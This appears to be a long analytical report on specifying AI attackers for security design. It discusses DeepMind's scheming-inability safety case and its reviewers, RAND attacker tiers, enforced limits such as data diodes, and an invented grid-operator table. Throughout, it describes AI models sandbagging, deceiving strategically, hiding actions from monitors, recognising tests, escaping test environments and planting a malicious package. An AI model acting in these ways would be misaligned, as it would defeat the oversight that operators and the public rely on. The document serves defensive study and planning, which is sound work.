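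A model's developer can train it to do its best. In AISI's contest, training on a single demonstration restored the hidden skills. The developer can also give the model better tools. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes hacking tests in which the company gave that model web search and more tools than earlier models had, accepting that the scores would no longer be strictly comparable. If an intelligence service trained and armed a terrorist group to find out how capable it could become, it would create the threat it wanted to measure. Developers take a smaller risk of the same kind, but they can delete the model afterwards.

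For some skills, the developer's own work is evidence of what an AI can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's rules for handling severe risks from its models, says outsiders may work harder than Google to bring out most of the dangerous abilities. It makes an exception for AI research, where Google doesn't expect other groups to try significantly harder, so Google's own rate of progress is informative.

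An AI that is only software also can't carry explosives or cut a fence unless it recruits people or takes control of machines, so several rows of the IAEA's table would initially be blank for it.

| What a developer can do | Uncertainty this reduces | Uncertainty that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Run a task many times | Luck in a single attempt | Whether the task resembles a real attack |
| Restore an earlier state and change one thing | Why the AI made a particular choice | How it would act after months of work and accumulated notes |
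| Train it on the task | Poor instructions, and much deliberate underperformance | Skills that nobody knows how to train or grade |
| Read its reasoning and internal activity | What it was trying to do, if the record shows it | Reasoning it doesn't write down, and activity nobody can interpret |
| Keep it away from machines and accomplices | Most physical abilities | Whether it can persuade or pay someone to help |

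Most of the entries in the middle column are about what the AI did in a test, or why it did it. A developer needs a further argument to show what the AI couldn't do in a real attack.

### DeepMind's case that a model could not scheme

Developers call this an *inability argument*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses the term for an argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* distinguishes two versions. *Scheming inability* is the argument that the AI lacks the awareness or reasoning to pursue hidden aims. *Harm inability* is the argument that a scheming AI couldn't cause the harm even if nobody tried to stop it.

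The most developed public example comes from Google DeepMind. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong et al., 2025) presents a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming when the company used it internally.

They considered three ways a misaligned AI might cause such harm from inside a company: by sabotaging its code, research or decisions. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from doing this, so an AI under similar oversight would need *stealth*, the ability to get around that oversight, at the level of the best humans. It would also need at least basic *situational awareness*, the ability to work out relevant facts about its own deployment and use them.

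If severe harm requires both stealth and awareness, showing that the model lacks either one is enough to rule it out. Suppose that, after testing, there is a 10 percent chance that the model has the stealth and a 10 percent chance that it has the awareness. The chance that it has both is 1 percent only if the two are independent. A model that was sandbagging might fail both sets of tests for the same reason, and the chance that it has both abilities could then be close to 10 percent.

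DeepMind wrote five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In one stealth test, the model has to resolve as many customer support tickets as possible. It can go faster by breaking the company's rules, but it fails if an overseer catches it. Other stealth tests require it to hide evidence of its actions, or to word prohibited content so that a filter misses it. In one awareness test, the model has to write an angry email while a filter blocks swear words, so it has to find the filter in its own settings and switch it off.

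In Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of the five stealth challenges and two of the eleven awareness challenges, with 50 trials on each. Its highest success rate on an awareness challenge was 42 percent, on a task that required it to give itself access to more tools. It failed every trial on eight of the eleven awareness challenges. Google concluded that the model often failed to reason through its situation and find a credible strategy.

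These results are better evidence than officials have for nearly any human group, but they are less one-sided than the conclusion suggests. The model succeeded about 44 and 35 percent of the time on the two stealth tests it solved, similar to human performance. Even after 50 straight failures on a task, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 6 percent.

### What the outside reviewers found

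In April 2026, six reviewers published an assessment after spending about a day a week on the safety case for three months. They praised DeepMind for deciding to release the tests and for making a clear claim that avoided the harder problem of proving the model's aims were good. They also found the argument unusually open about its weak points. They then tried to refute it, as engineers normally do when reviewing a safety case.

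*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* grades how strongly the test results support each step of the safety case. It finds moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably do what the tests measured, but only weak support for the claim that matters for security, that the model lacked the stealth or awareness it would need in actual use.

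One reason is that the tests overlap. Nine of the eleven awareness tests require the model to realise the same thing, that it can't finish its task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Of the five stealth tests, they thought only two gave much support to DeepMind's claim and two others were weak evidence against it.

A model might also fail an awareness test even when it is aware. In a later Google transcript of a test with a faulty calculator, Gemini 3 Pro considered repairing the calculator. It then reasoned that in environments like this one, a tool may be meant to give strange results, so the usual thing is to go along with them. If a run ended there, the model would fail a test of situational awareness despite having noticed both the fault and the artificial setting.

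The reviewers also objected that DeepMind had tested only the model at the centre of a deployment. They divided a realistic deployment into eleven components, including memory, tools, permissions, monitors and human reviewers. The objection is slightly overstated, because DeepMind ran the model in a scaffold that prompted it to plan and reflect. But a deployed agent may be given facts about its surroundings that it had to discover in the tests, and it can collect more from one session to the next.

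Their most damaging criticism is that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, a software error caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million. In both cases, a bad change that nobody had tried to hide passed through ordinary controls into a system with enormous reach.

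Of the two incidents, only the CrowdStrike failure clearly meets the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which includes losses above $1 billion. Both were also accidents, and someone who planted such a flaw deliberately would have to make it look like a mistake. Still, it seems much easier to get one bad change approved than to deceive a whole company for months, and DeepMind's case depends on the AI having to do the latter.

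That premise also makes the case less of an inability argument than it appears. If the AI is safe because the company's staff would catch it, the argument depends on the staff as well as the AI, and it could fail without any change in the model, for example if staff became too busy to check its code. The reviewers found that DeepMind had not specified this oversight in operational terms. They also pointed to DeepMind's own decision-sabotage results, in which models swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 percent of the time without detection.

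The reviewers could not tell whether Google had relied on the case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as research. If it was research, some of their criticisms hold it to a standard it was never meant to meet. They had little contact with DeepMind and described the gaps as typical of the field.

### Have inability claims survived better models?

DeepMind expected its argument to hold for immediate successors within four months. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not tied this period to any measurable criterion. They also saw a more basic problem in that companies are trying to give their products many of the abilities that the argument assumes they lack. An assistant is more useful if it understands its own tools and settings, can plan, or can tell what a person believes.

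Google made a similar argument for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Its results show how differently two inability claims can age.

| Test | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Stealth challenges solved | 2 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Situational awareness challenges solved | 2 of 11 | 3 of 11 |
| Hard hacking challenges solved, first set | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Newer hacking challenges solved from start to finish | Not reported | 0 of 13 |

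The scores for stealth and awareness barely moved, so that claim still held after four months. In hacking, the model solved nearly all of the test that had supported the earlier conclusion. Google still judged that the model had not reached the company's critical level for cyberattacks, based partly on the harder set of challenges. It is sensible to replace a test that has become too easy, but if a company can always write a harder one, it can always say that its newest model fails its hardest test, however dangerous the model is. Google had also changed its framework that September to put more weight on expected real-world harm and less on ability alone.

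Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency to deceive strategically in certain limited circumstances. Google still decided that severe harm was very unlikely, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The argument from inability, which in 2025 had been a reason not to worry about a hypothetical bad motive, was now the main reason given for not worrying much about deception that testers had seen.

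Google looked for sandbagging in the transcripts and found none, but it did find signs that the model recognised artificial settings. In one passage, the model described its task as "likely a test of my ability to modify my own environment". The task was an easier version of a situational awareness challenge, and Google left that version out of its reported scores, but recognising the test still shows a fair amount of situational awareness.

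The claim still held for the next model, but by a smaller margin. According to the commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google reported gains on the misalignment tests and some impressive results but gave no details, and said the model was too inconsistent to reach the level.

In April 2026 Google revised its framework to cover the case where the claim no longer holds. The framework sets a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, which a model reaches when it has enough of both that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google will then periodically assess the remaining risk, and may consider the model's tendencies and Google's own defences as well as the model's abilities. It could approve a model with the dangerous abilities if it judged the model very unlikely to have the tendencies needed to cause significant harm.

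It is harder to bound an AI attacker by its tendencies. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* found misbehaviour in about 2 to 3 percent of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8 percent when an automated tester tried to provoke it. It also found notably more reasoning about scheming in Gemini 3 models than in Gemini 2.5. The models sometimes recognised that a scenario was a test, and then usually behaved more safely. A rate of 2 percent in such scenarios may be reassuring about ordinary use, but it is little guide to how much damage the model could do when it does misbehave.

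Other companies can no longer make some of their inability claims. OpenAI can't argue that GPT-6 Astra lacks the skill for serious hacking after rating it Critical. METR found that agents inside four companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. That rules out the simplest inability argument for those agents, but not the claim that they would fail at something larger. So far, inability arguments have lasted for months or a year or two, and have failed first in the fields where models improve fastest.

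### Is skill in tests the same as power in the world?

A second objection is that, although nobody can bound an AI's skill, this doesn't matter much. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known version in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that a highly capable AI could still have little power, because people decide whether it gets the access, money and institutional cooperation it needs.

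They also expect people to be slow to let an AI run anything important where mistakes are dangerous. The AI would first have to prove reliable at less important work, where people would discover any bad behavior. They doubt that AI can do much better than trained people in a few fields, including forecasting and persuasion, because thinking harder can't remove all of the error.

This argument is attractive for a threat specification because designers could leave the row for skill open and limit what the AI can reach. The CrowdStrike failure supports the distinction between skill and access, since the update needed no intelligence and did its damage because of where it was installed. But it also shows the danger of relying on that distinction, because an AI with similar access would need very little skill to do great harm.

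The proposed trial period works well against an AI that is clumsy or misreads its instructions, but badly against one that behaves well until it has the access it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can address during testing and use. They may be right, but this again raises the question of whether the AI is showing testers what it can do.

A good record can also weaken the controls meant to limit the AI's power. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how this might happen without any bad intent. A team begins by using an AI for small jobs such as writing documentation. The AI does well, so the team gives it more freedom and checks it less, until it writes most of the software and few people understand the result. The reviewers consider this scenario highly plausible without strong oversight,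 and they see gradual trust as the route by which a company could lose control, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a filter. Which description is more accurate probably varies by industry. A nuclear regulator is likely to move more slowly than a software company whose competitors already use the same tools.

The July attack offers some evidence for both sides. The agents got into systems they had no authority over, so skill can sometimes create access. But they never obtained anything like an independent source of money or computing, and most of them lost their power when their runs ended.

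Later in 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with forecasters who expect much faster change. Both sides agreed that AI systems shouldn't control critical systems, and that a far more capable kind of AI, if it arrived soon, would not be a normal technology. They therefore disagree partly about timing. The distinction between skill and power gives a designer a usable limit as long as people don't give AI control of critical systems.

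### What if designers assume an unlimited attacker?

Engineers need some bound on an attacker's capabilities to choose between security plans. If a designer assumes that an AI can defeat any software control and persuade any employee to help it, adding a second monitor makes no difference, because the AI is assumed to defeat both. The designer can't say which of two plans is safer or when to stop spending. The only advice consistent with the assumption is to switch the AI off, and an organisation that has already decided to use it will probably ignore that advice.

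The IAEA's credibility rule and the American exemption for attacks by enemy states both avoid this problem. Without some such rule nobody could design a fence, though either might seem complacent to someone who pictures the worst attacker imaginable.

Demands for near-certainty can have a similar effect. The reviewers of DeepMind's case note that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this through behavioural tests alone. By the rule of three, showing such a low probability would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. At $10 each, roughly what AISI's longer hacking runs cost, those trials would cost $30 billion. The reviewers' method also requires that no remaining credible doubt could change the conclusion. Applied literally, that standard might block the deployment of every current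 frontier model.

If nobody can meet a standard, a company might write a long safety case, label the unanswered doubts as accepted risks, and carry on as before instead of shutting down. The reviewers say that a safety case helps only if the organisation uses it to understand the risks, and they warn against treating it as a document written to show compliance. They recommend matching the rigour of the argument to how severe the harm could be, how many people it could reach, and how easily someone could stop it.

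The objection is right about design, but it isn't evidence of what attackers can do. The NRC's commissioners removed weapons from their description partly because private guards might not be able to cope with them, but this didn't make those weapons harder for terrorists to buy. Similarly, an engineer's need for a number doesn't make any particular number an upper bound. The lack of a defensible bound doesn't mean that the AI can do anything, either. A designer can plan for a stated level of skill, as nuclear planners do, if the description makes clear that the level is a choice and that somebody is responsible for attacks that exceed it.

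### Who can use these advantages, and for how long?

An AI is easier to study than a terrorist group only for people who have the model itself. Even the outside groups that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google couldn't retrain it or look inside it. *Gemini 2.5* reports that they could send it inputs and read its outputs for a number of weeks, with the option of turning down the safety filters, and that the version they tested was not the final one. A power company that rents a model probably has less access. If the hostile AI belongs to a foreign government, or runs from stolen weights on unknown machines, defenders have to rely on intelligence reports and the traces of earlier attacks, as they would with a terrorist group.

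Even with full access, how much testers learn from a thousand trials depends on whether the model was trying. They can be least sure that it was when testing the skills DeepMind's argument was about, because a model that is very good at stealth could use that skill to appear bad at it. The reviewers conclude that such tests are useful only for a limited time, and that DeepMind had no way to tell when they had stopped being useful.

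The results also apply only to the system that the developer tested. Engineers who certify an aircraft can usually rely on their evidence until the next design change. But *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* points out that many organisations build on models that another company maintains, and that the supplier may change the model without notice. The operator would then have test results for a model it no longer uses.

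## What can a threat specification say instead of a fixed limit?

An operator that can't state an upper bound on an AI's abilities still has to give its engineers something to design against. It can put an expiry date on the limit, add a margin, choose a standard type of attacker, restrict what the AI can reach, or assume the attacker gets in and work to reduce the damage. Each approach replaces the claim about the attacker's maximum ability with a different assumption, and some of these are much easier to check.

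| What the specification states | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A limit with an expiry date and review triggers | Somebody will notice a change and can respond in time | The change is hidden, or the defences take years to rebuild |
| A margin above measured ability | Testers know roughly how large their error is | The model underperformed on purpose, or the test had no harder tasks |
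| A tier of attacker | Skill, money, numbers and access rise together | The attacker is strong in one respect and weak in another |
| Limits that the defender enforces | The restrictions work and stay in place | Somebody sets one up wrongly, or the AI gets around it |
| The worst consequences, with the attacker already inside | Engineers can list the worst events and prevent them | Nobody thought of the event, or no device can stop it |

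### Limits that expire

A dated limit is the smallest change to existing practice. Officials state a level of skill based on the latest tests, a date after which nobody may rely on it, and a list of events that would end it early. A shorter period means the limit has to allow for less growth. If time horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year but only about 2.8-fold in six months.

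The easiest triggers to use are the operator's decisions, such as installing a new model version, raising the token budget or granting a new permission. Changes in an AI's behaviour are harder to define. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Their paper, *AI Loss of Control Risk*, lists seven warning signs, including deception, resistance to being shut down, and attempts to get resources without permission.

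The scale runs from level 0, with no signs anywhere, to level 5, where people have lost control and corrective measures don't work. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research, level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 includes measurable harm. An operator could decide in advance to review its specification at level 3 and suspend its agents at level 4.

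These signs concern what AI systems tend to do, so a capable model that behaved well would not trigger any of them. An operator would need at least one trigger based on ability, such as a report from AISI that a model had completed a kind of attack that no earlier model could. The levels also separate research from real use, and the July attack on Hugging Face is hard to place because it began in a test and reached a real company.

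A limit that expires in six months is little help for planning a building that takes three years to construct. This problem affects *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting leading AI companies against the most capable states. Its first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised chips. The aim is for companies to be able to reach this level of protection by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

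Other operators could split their specifications similarly. They would assume a very strong attacker from the start when designing defences that are slow and expensive to build, and use the dated limit for permissions and computing budgets, which they can change in a day.

### Margins and the burden of proof

A safety margin works when testers know roughly how wrong a measurement might be. They can sometimes estimate how much a small token budget lowers a model's score, but they can't estimate how much sandbagging lowers it. For example, if a model deliberately scores zero, doubling the score to add a margin still gives zero.

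Another option is to treat a model as having a dangerous ability until someone shows it doesn't. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model had reached the company's Critical level for hacking (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, it classified Astra as Critical and said it would give only a small group of testers access to the model's full hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

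For 25 days, OpenAI took precautions against a level of ability it had not confirmed. AISI's results from Zero Energy, which support the Critical rating, did not appear until December. In this case the precautions were justified, and waiting for outside evidence would have delayed them by about four months.

The rule becomes less useful as tests get worse. A company with poor tests can't rule out anything, so it would have to give every new model the highest rating, and the rating would no longer help anyone choose between defences. To avoid this, the company has to say in advance what evidence would count against a model having the ability. The rating also doesn't determine what the company does with the model. OpenAI released Astra in the same month it rated the model Critical, though the rating did affect the safeguards and who got access.

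### Sorting attackers into tiers

Designers can also choose which standard category of attacker they want to stop, instead of estimating one attacker's limit. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the non-profit research organisation RAND, uses five such categories for operations to steal a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five to the theft of research ideas.

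| Category | Comparable to | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One person with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3. Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with varied experience | A year | Up to $10 million |
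| 5. Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

To match defences to attackers, RAND consulted experts on how feasible 38 methods of attack were for each category of attacker, on a scale from 1 to 5. If a method scores above 1 for criminal gangs, for example, the defences against it belong in the security level for gangs or a lower one. A company that wants to resist gangs can start from the resulting list of measures. Which category to defend against is a policy decision, as it is in a design basis threat.

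RAND acknowledges that it combined several different qualities into one simplified scale, where each category has all the abilities of those below it. The experts agreed much more about the three weaker categories than about the two stronger ones. RAND also warns that the scores describe what was feasible at the time and may be too low, partly because most operations by well-resourced states never become public.

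A single scale suits human attackers fairly well, because money can hire skilled people, but it suits an AI badly. An amateur's $1,000 would pay for nearly six typical runs by GPT-6.2 Astra against Zero Energy, each lasting less than a day. Measured by time and money, this is a category 1 attack, but it defeats a network that AISI had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. The attacker would still need access to such a model without its usual safeguards.

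An AI agent that already works for its target is even harder to categorize. RAND puts insiders in category 3, assuming they have a lot of access but much less expertise than a criminal gang. An AI agent could have both access and expertise, but no money or physical strength. A designer could give it a separate category for each quality, but that would mean filling in the IAEA's table again, row by row.

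Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss AI mainly as a route for other attackers. For example, a coding assistant might show restricted information to an employee who isn't cleared to see it, or somebody might poison a model's training data so that the model leaks secrets later. They don't give hostile AI its own category.

### Tiers based on what the attacker knows

Tiers based on what attackers know, rather than on their numbers or budget, may suit AI better. Li, Rowland and Hewes sort hackers this way in *A Cyber-Capability Model for Compromise of I&C System Functions at Nuclear Facilities*, and propose the model as a starting point for a design basis threat for cyber attacks. I&C, or instrumentation and control, is the equipment that measures and runs a plant.

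| Tier | What the attacker understands | Example of an attack | What defenders have to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT hacker | Ordinary computers and networks | Flood the network so that operators lose contact with a controller | Addresses and volume of traffic |
| Industrial control hacker | Also control equipment and the language it uses | Send a valid command that stops a controller | The commands inside each message |
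| Nuclear process hacker | Also how this particular plant works | Replace a dangerous water-level reading with a normal one | Temperatures, pressures and other physical values |

Each tier can do worse damage than the one before. IT hackers mostly make equipment fail, which operators notice. Process hackers can change how the plant runs without anyone noticing. Li and colleagues assume that only process hackers could cause an unacceptable release of radiation by sabotaging a plant.

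That assumption helps an operator, because the operator can partly control how much the AI knows about the plant. A model may learn about computers and industrial equipment from its training data, but it is less likely to have seen this plant's control logic unless somebody gives it the documents. The operator can therefore lower the AI's tier by withholding them, if the AI can do its job without them. But an AI that looks for faults in the plant probably needs the information that would put it in the top tier.

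The barrier may also have fallen. Li and colleagues point out that ready-made attack software reduces the knowledge an attacker needs. They cite CRASHOVERRIDE, malware built to disrupt electricity grids. The security company Dragos found that attackers could reuse it immediately in parts of Europe and Asia, and could extend it to other industries by learning how those industries worked. A capable AI might work out much of this from live readings, though it could hardly test its guesses without being noticed.

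### Limits that the defender enforces

Withholding documents is one limit that doesn't depend on measuring the attacker. The most carefully specified example is in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, in which a company keeps its most valuable models on isolated computers called weight enclaves and uses hardware to cap how fast data can leave.

RAND estimated in 2024 that the weights of leading models took up terabytes of storage. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and the company caps outbound data at 100 kilobytes a second, copying them out takes about 231 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection and nobody notices. The calculation depends only on the size of the file and the speed of the connection, which the company can measure, and not on the thief's skill.

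Thiergart and colleagues state that the cap assumes the weights are much larger than the data that has to leave for normal work. If that stops being true, the company needs another control. The cap also protects only against the theft of large files. At the capped speed, a one-page set of instructions leaves in a fraction of a second, and a command that cuts off a city's electricity could be even smaller. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a brief conversation can reveal a valuable research idea.

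For short messages, the operator has to control which way data flows instead of how much. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes facilities that use data diodes, devices that let data through in only one direction. These facilities would have limited connectivity and software that staff can't freely change, which many businesses would find hard to accept.

A restriction can also fail without anyone defeating it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured hacking evaluations. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only inside the company, and the evaluations dated back to April. Mythos 5 had put a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the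 package ran on 15 systems.

OpenAI's agents had to find a way out of their test environment before they could attack Hugging Face. Anthropic's case shows that an ordinary setup mistake can have a similar result. A threat table for those evaluations might have listed access to outside systems as "none, enforced", which would have been wrong from the first day. The camera at Y-12 was also nominally an enforced control, but it was broken.

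Operators therefore have to test their restrictions as regularly as they test the AI. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires organisations to test whether data can get out, but lets them choose how often. They also describe a harder problem, which is that an attacker might get data out by combining operations that are each authorised. Checking the permissions one by one would not reveal this, and current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent it.

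### Starting from the damage

*Consequence-Driven Cyber-Informed Engineering*, from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, tells operators of critical infrastructure to assume that a skilled, determined attacker who targets their network "can and will" get in. Two of the laboratory's staff, Virginia Wright and Curtis St. Michel, told the trade publication Industrial Cyber that even the best cyber defence leaves ways in, such as tampering with supplies or using an insider. An AI agent that works for the operator is inside from the start, so the assumption fits it unusually well.

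The method has four phases. In the first, described in *CCE Phase 1*, the operator decides which events would most harm its critical functions. Specialists from the laboratory and the company then work out how an attacker could cause those events. According to the laboratory's fact sheet, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), this produces engineering changes, process controls and cyber defences that limit what an intruder can damage.

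Suppose a hacker could destroy a pump by running it too fast. A better password makes this harder for some attackers. A mechanical governor that keeps the pump from exceeding a safe speed stops every attacker who can't physically reach the pump. The designer needs to know how fast the pump can safely turn, which is much easier to establish than how well an AI can hack.

Peterson (2021), a specialist in industrial security, liked much of the method but was disappointed that it is not mainly about reducing consequences. This matters more for AI than for most attackers. If an operator's plan is largely better monitoring and stronger access controls, its success again depends on the attacker's skill.

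The method also works only for harms that engineers can foresee and physically prevent. No mechanical device stops an AI from giving subtly bad advice, copying confidential plans or planting errors in safety research. The laboratory calls the process a considerable undertaking, so operators will probably apply it only to their most important functions.

### How current documents treat an AI insider

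Two documents from 2026 describe an AI model as a possible insider, but neither fully describes the threat. Thiergart and colleagues call misaligned or compromised models "a distinct form of insider threat" that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems. Their March draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI. They expect defences against hostile states to provide much of the same protection, and say later versions will probably address the threat more directly.

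That is partly right. The cap on outgoing data applies to a model trying to escape as well as to a spy trying to steal it. Under the draft, experiments written by AI also run in confined environments with limited privileges, outside the enclaves. But much of the draft's protection against insiders consists of vetting people, and a model can't be vetted that way.

Some measures could conflict. The draft suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to save bandwidth. Anyone monitoring the model from outside would then lose the text most likely to reveal a hidden aim. A company could solve this by putting the monitor inside the enclave, but the draft doesn't discuss that option.

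*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, by staff of Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, proposes that the US government extend its existing insider programmes to AI models. Most of those programmes define an insider as a person, so they may not cover a model with the same access. But the official definition of insider risk includes harm that an insider causes "unwittingly", so officials wouldn't have to decide whether a model has intentions.

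The memo recommends at least three measures. Agencies would test each model adversarially in the setting where they plan to use it, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions, and add controls that prevent harm even if the model gets past the tests and the monitoring. They would also list the behaviours that disqualify a model from access. The memo describes reliability as a "continuously validated operational condition", which in effect makes it a limit that soon expires and has to be checked again. Many buyers would check it only once, at purchase.

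The memo goes too far in calling the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. An agency that suspends a dishonest employee loses one worker, but if one copy of a model does something disqualifying, every copy is suspect. The US military's GenAI.mil platform has had over 1.3 million users, and if even a fraction of those users relied on one model, officials would be under great pressure not to withdraw it. An agency that wants to remain able to disqualify a model needs to have a replacement ready or be able to work without one.

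Work on standards is at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, says that standards should specify what to protect, from which threats, and what counts as adequate protection. It also says they should cover collusion between agents and the boundaries within which agents can act, and should keep up with the threat as it changes, but it doesn't describe that threat.

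### A completed table for a grid operator

An invented company, Northmoor Grid, shows how these approaches could fit together. It operates the high-voltage lines for a region of two million people. It runs 40 AI agents, all copies of one model, on its own servers. They forecast demand, plan maintenance and write office software. Human controllers decide when to switch lines on and off.

Northmoor starts with consequences. Its engineers worry most about damage to large transformers, which might take a year or more to replace, and about a blackout lasting several days. They protect the transformers with relays that cut the current when it reaches a dangerous level. Only someone standing at a relay can change its settings. They send readings to the agents through a data diode, so no command can travel back to the switches.

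The company then tests the model's hacking skill on a copy of its office network. The model takes over the network in 2 of 20 runs, each with a budget of 50 million tokens. That is a success rate of 10 percent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent. The 40 agents could also pool their daily budgets into 2 billion tokens, which is about 5.3 doublings of the budget for one run. If each doubling added 5.4 percentage points, as in the earlier example from AISI's data, the success rate would rise from 10 to about 39 percent.

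This estimate is crude, because 40 agents working in parallel aren't the same as one agent working for longer. But it is high enough that Northmoor stops refining it and assumes the agents can take over the office network whenever they try. Northmoor keeps the test result in the table as a trigger for review.

For speed, Northmoor starts from the fastest run through Zero Energy, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The median time fell by a factor of about 2.8 from one Astra model to the next. Another fall of that size would cut the fastest run to just under two hours, so the company plans for two hours.

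| Row | Entry | Basis | Review trigger | Who is responsible above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 40 copies | Enforced: server capacity | New servers, or a copy that nobody can explain | National cyber agency, if copies run elsewhere |
| Cooperation | All 40 act as one attacker with every permission | Assumed | Messages between agents outside approved channels | Northmoor, which shuts down all 40 |
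| Computing | 50 million tokens a day each | Enforced: software quota | Higher quota, or use above it | Cloud companies, if the agents get computing power elsewhere |
| Hacking skill in tests | 2 successes in 20 runs | Measured | New model version or scaffold, or a better result | The model's developer, which has to report new results |
| Hacking skill planned for | Can take over the whole office network | Assumed | Any sign that an agent can pass the diode | National cyber agency |
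| Knowledge | Grid layout and live readings | Assumed | Relay settings appear in a file that agents can read | Northmoor, which changes the settings by hand |
| Access to switches | None | Enforced: data diode | Any new connection, or a failed monthly test | National control centre, which can isolate the region |
| Influence on controllers | Can mislead them with false forecasts | Assumed | Controllers accept unchecked advice in more than 1 in 20 audited cases | National control centre, which makes its own forecasts |
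| Persistence | 24 hours, then the system erases memory | Enforced: software | Notes survive from an earlier session | Northmoor, which rebuilds the servers |
| Speed | A complete attack in two hours | Measured on other models, plus a margin | A faster attack in published tests | No outside body |
| Physical force | None, unless the agents recruit someone | Assumed | An agent contacts a contractor without permission | Police |

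The whole table expires after six months, or earlier if a trigger occurs. Some entries are less trustworthy than others. The diode is hardware, but the token quota and memory erasure are software, and Northmoor has already assumed that the agents can take over the office network. If the servers that enforce those two limits are on that network, both rows should be marked "assumed" and given more pessimistic figures. Northmoor can avoid this by running the controls on separate machines that the agents can't reach.

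The diode is also the entry managers are most likely to give up, because agents that could operate switches directly might balance the grid faster and save money. Replacing it with a two-way connection would change the most important row from enforced to assumed. The engineers would then have to check whether the relays alone could prevent the worst consequences on the list.

The last column is the hardest to fill in honestly. Northmoor can give a national cyber agency the role that the State has at a nuclear site, but the agency would have to agree, understand the company's systems and be ready to act within two hours. Probably few agencies could promise that to every grid operator. Northmoor therefore gives its duty engineer a switch that cuts power to the agents' servers without software. Outside bodies would mostly arrive later, to search for copies of the agents running elsewhere and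 help restore electricity.
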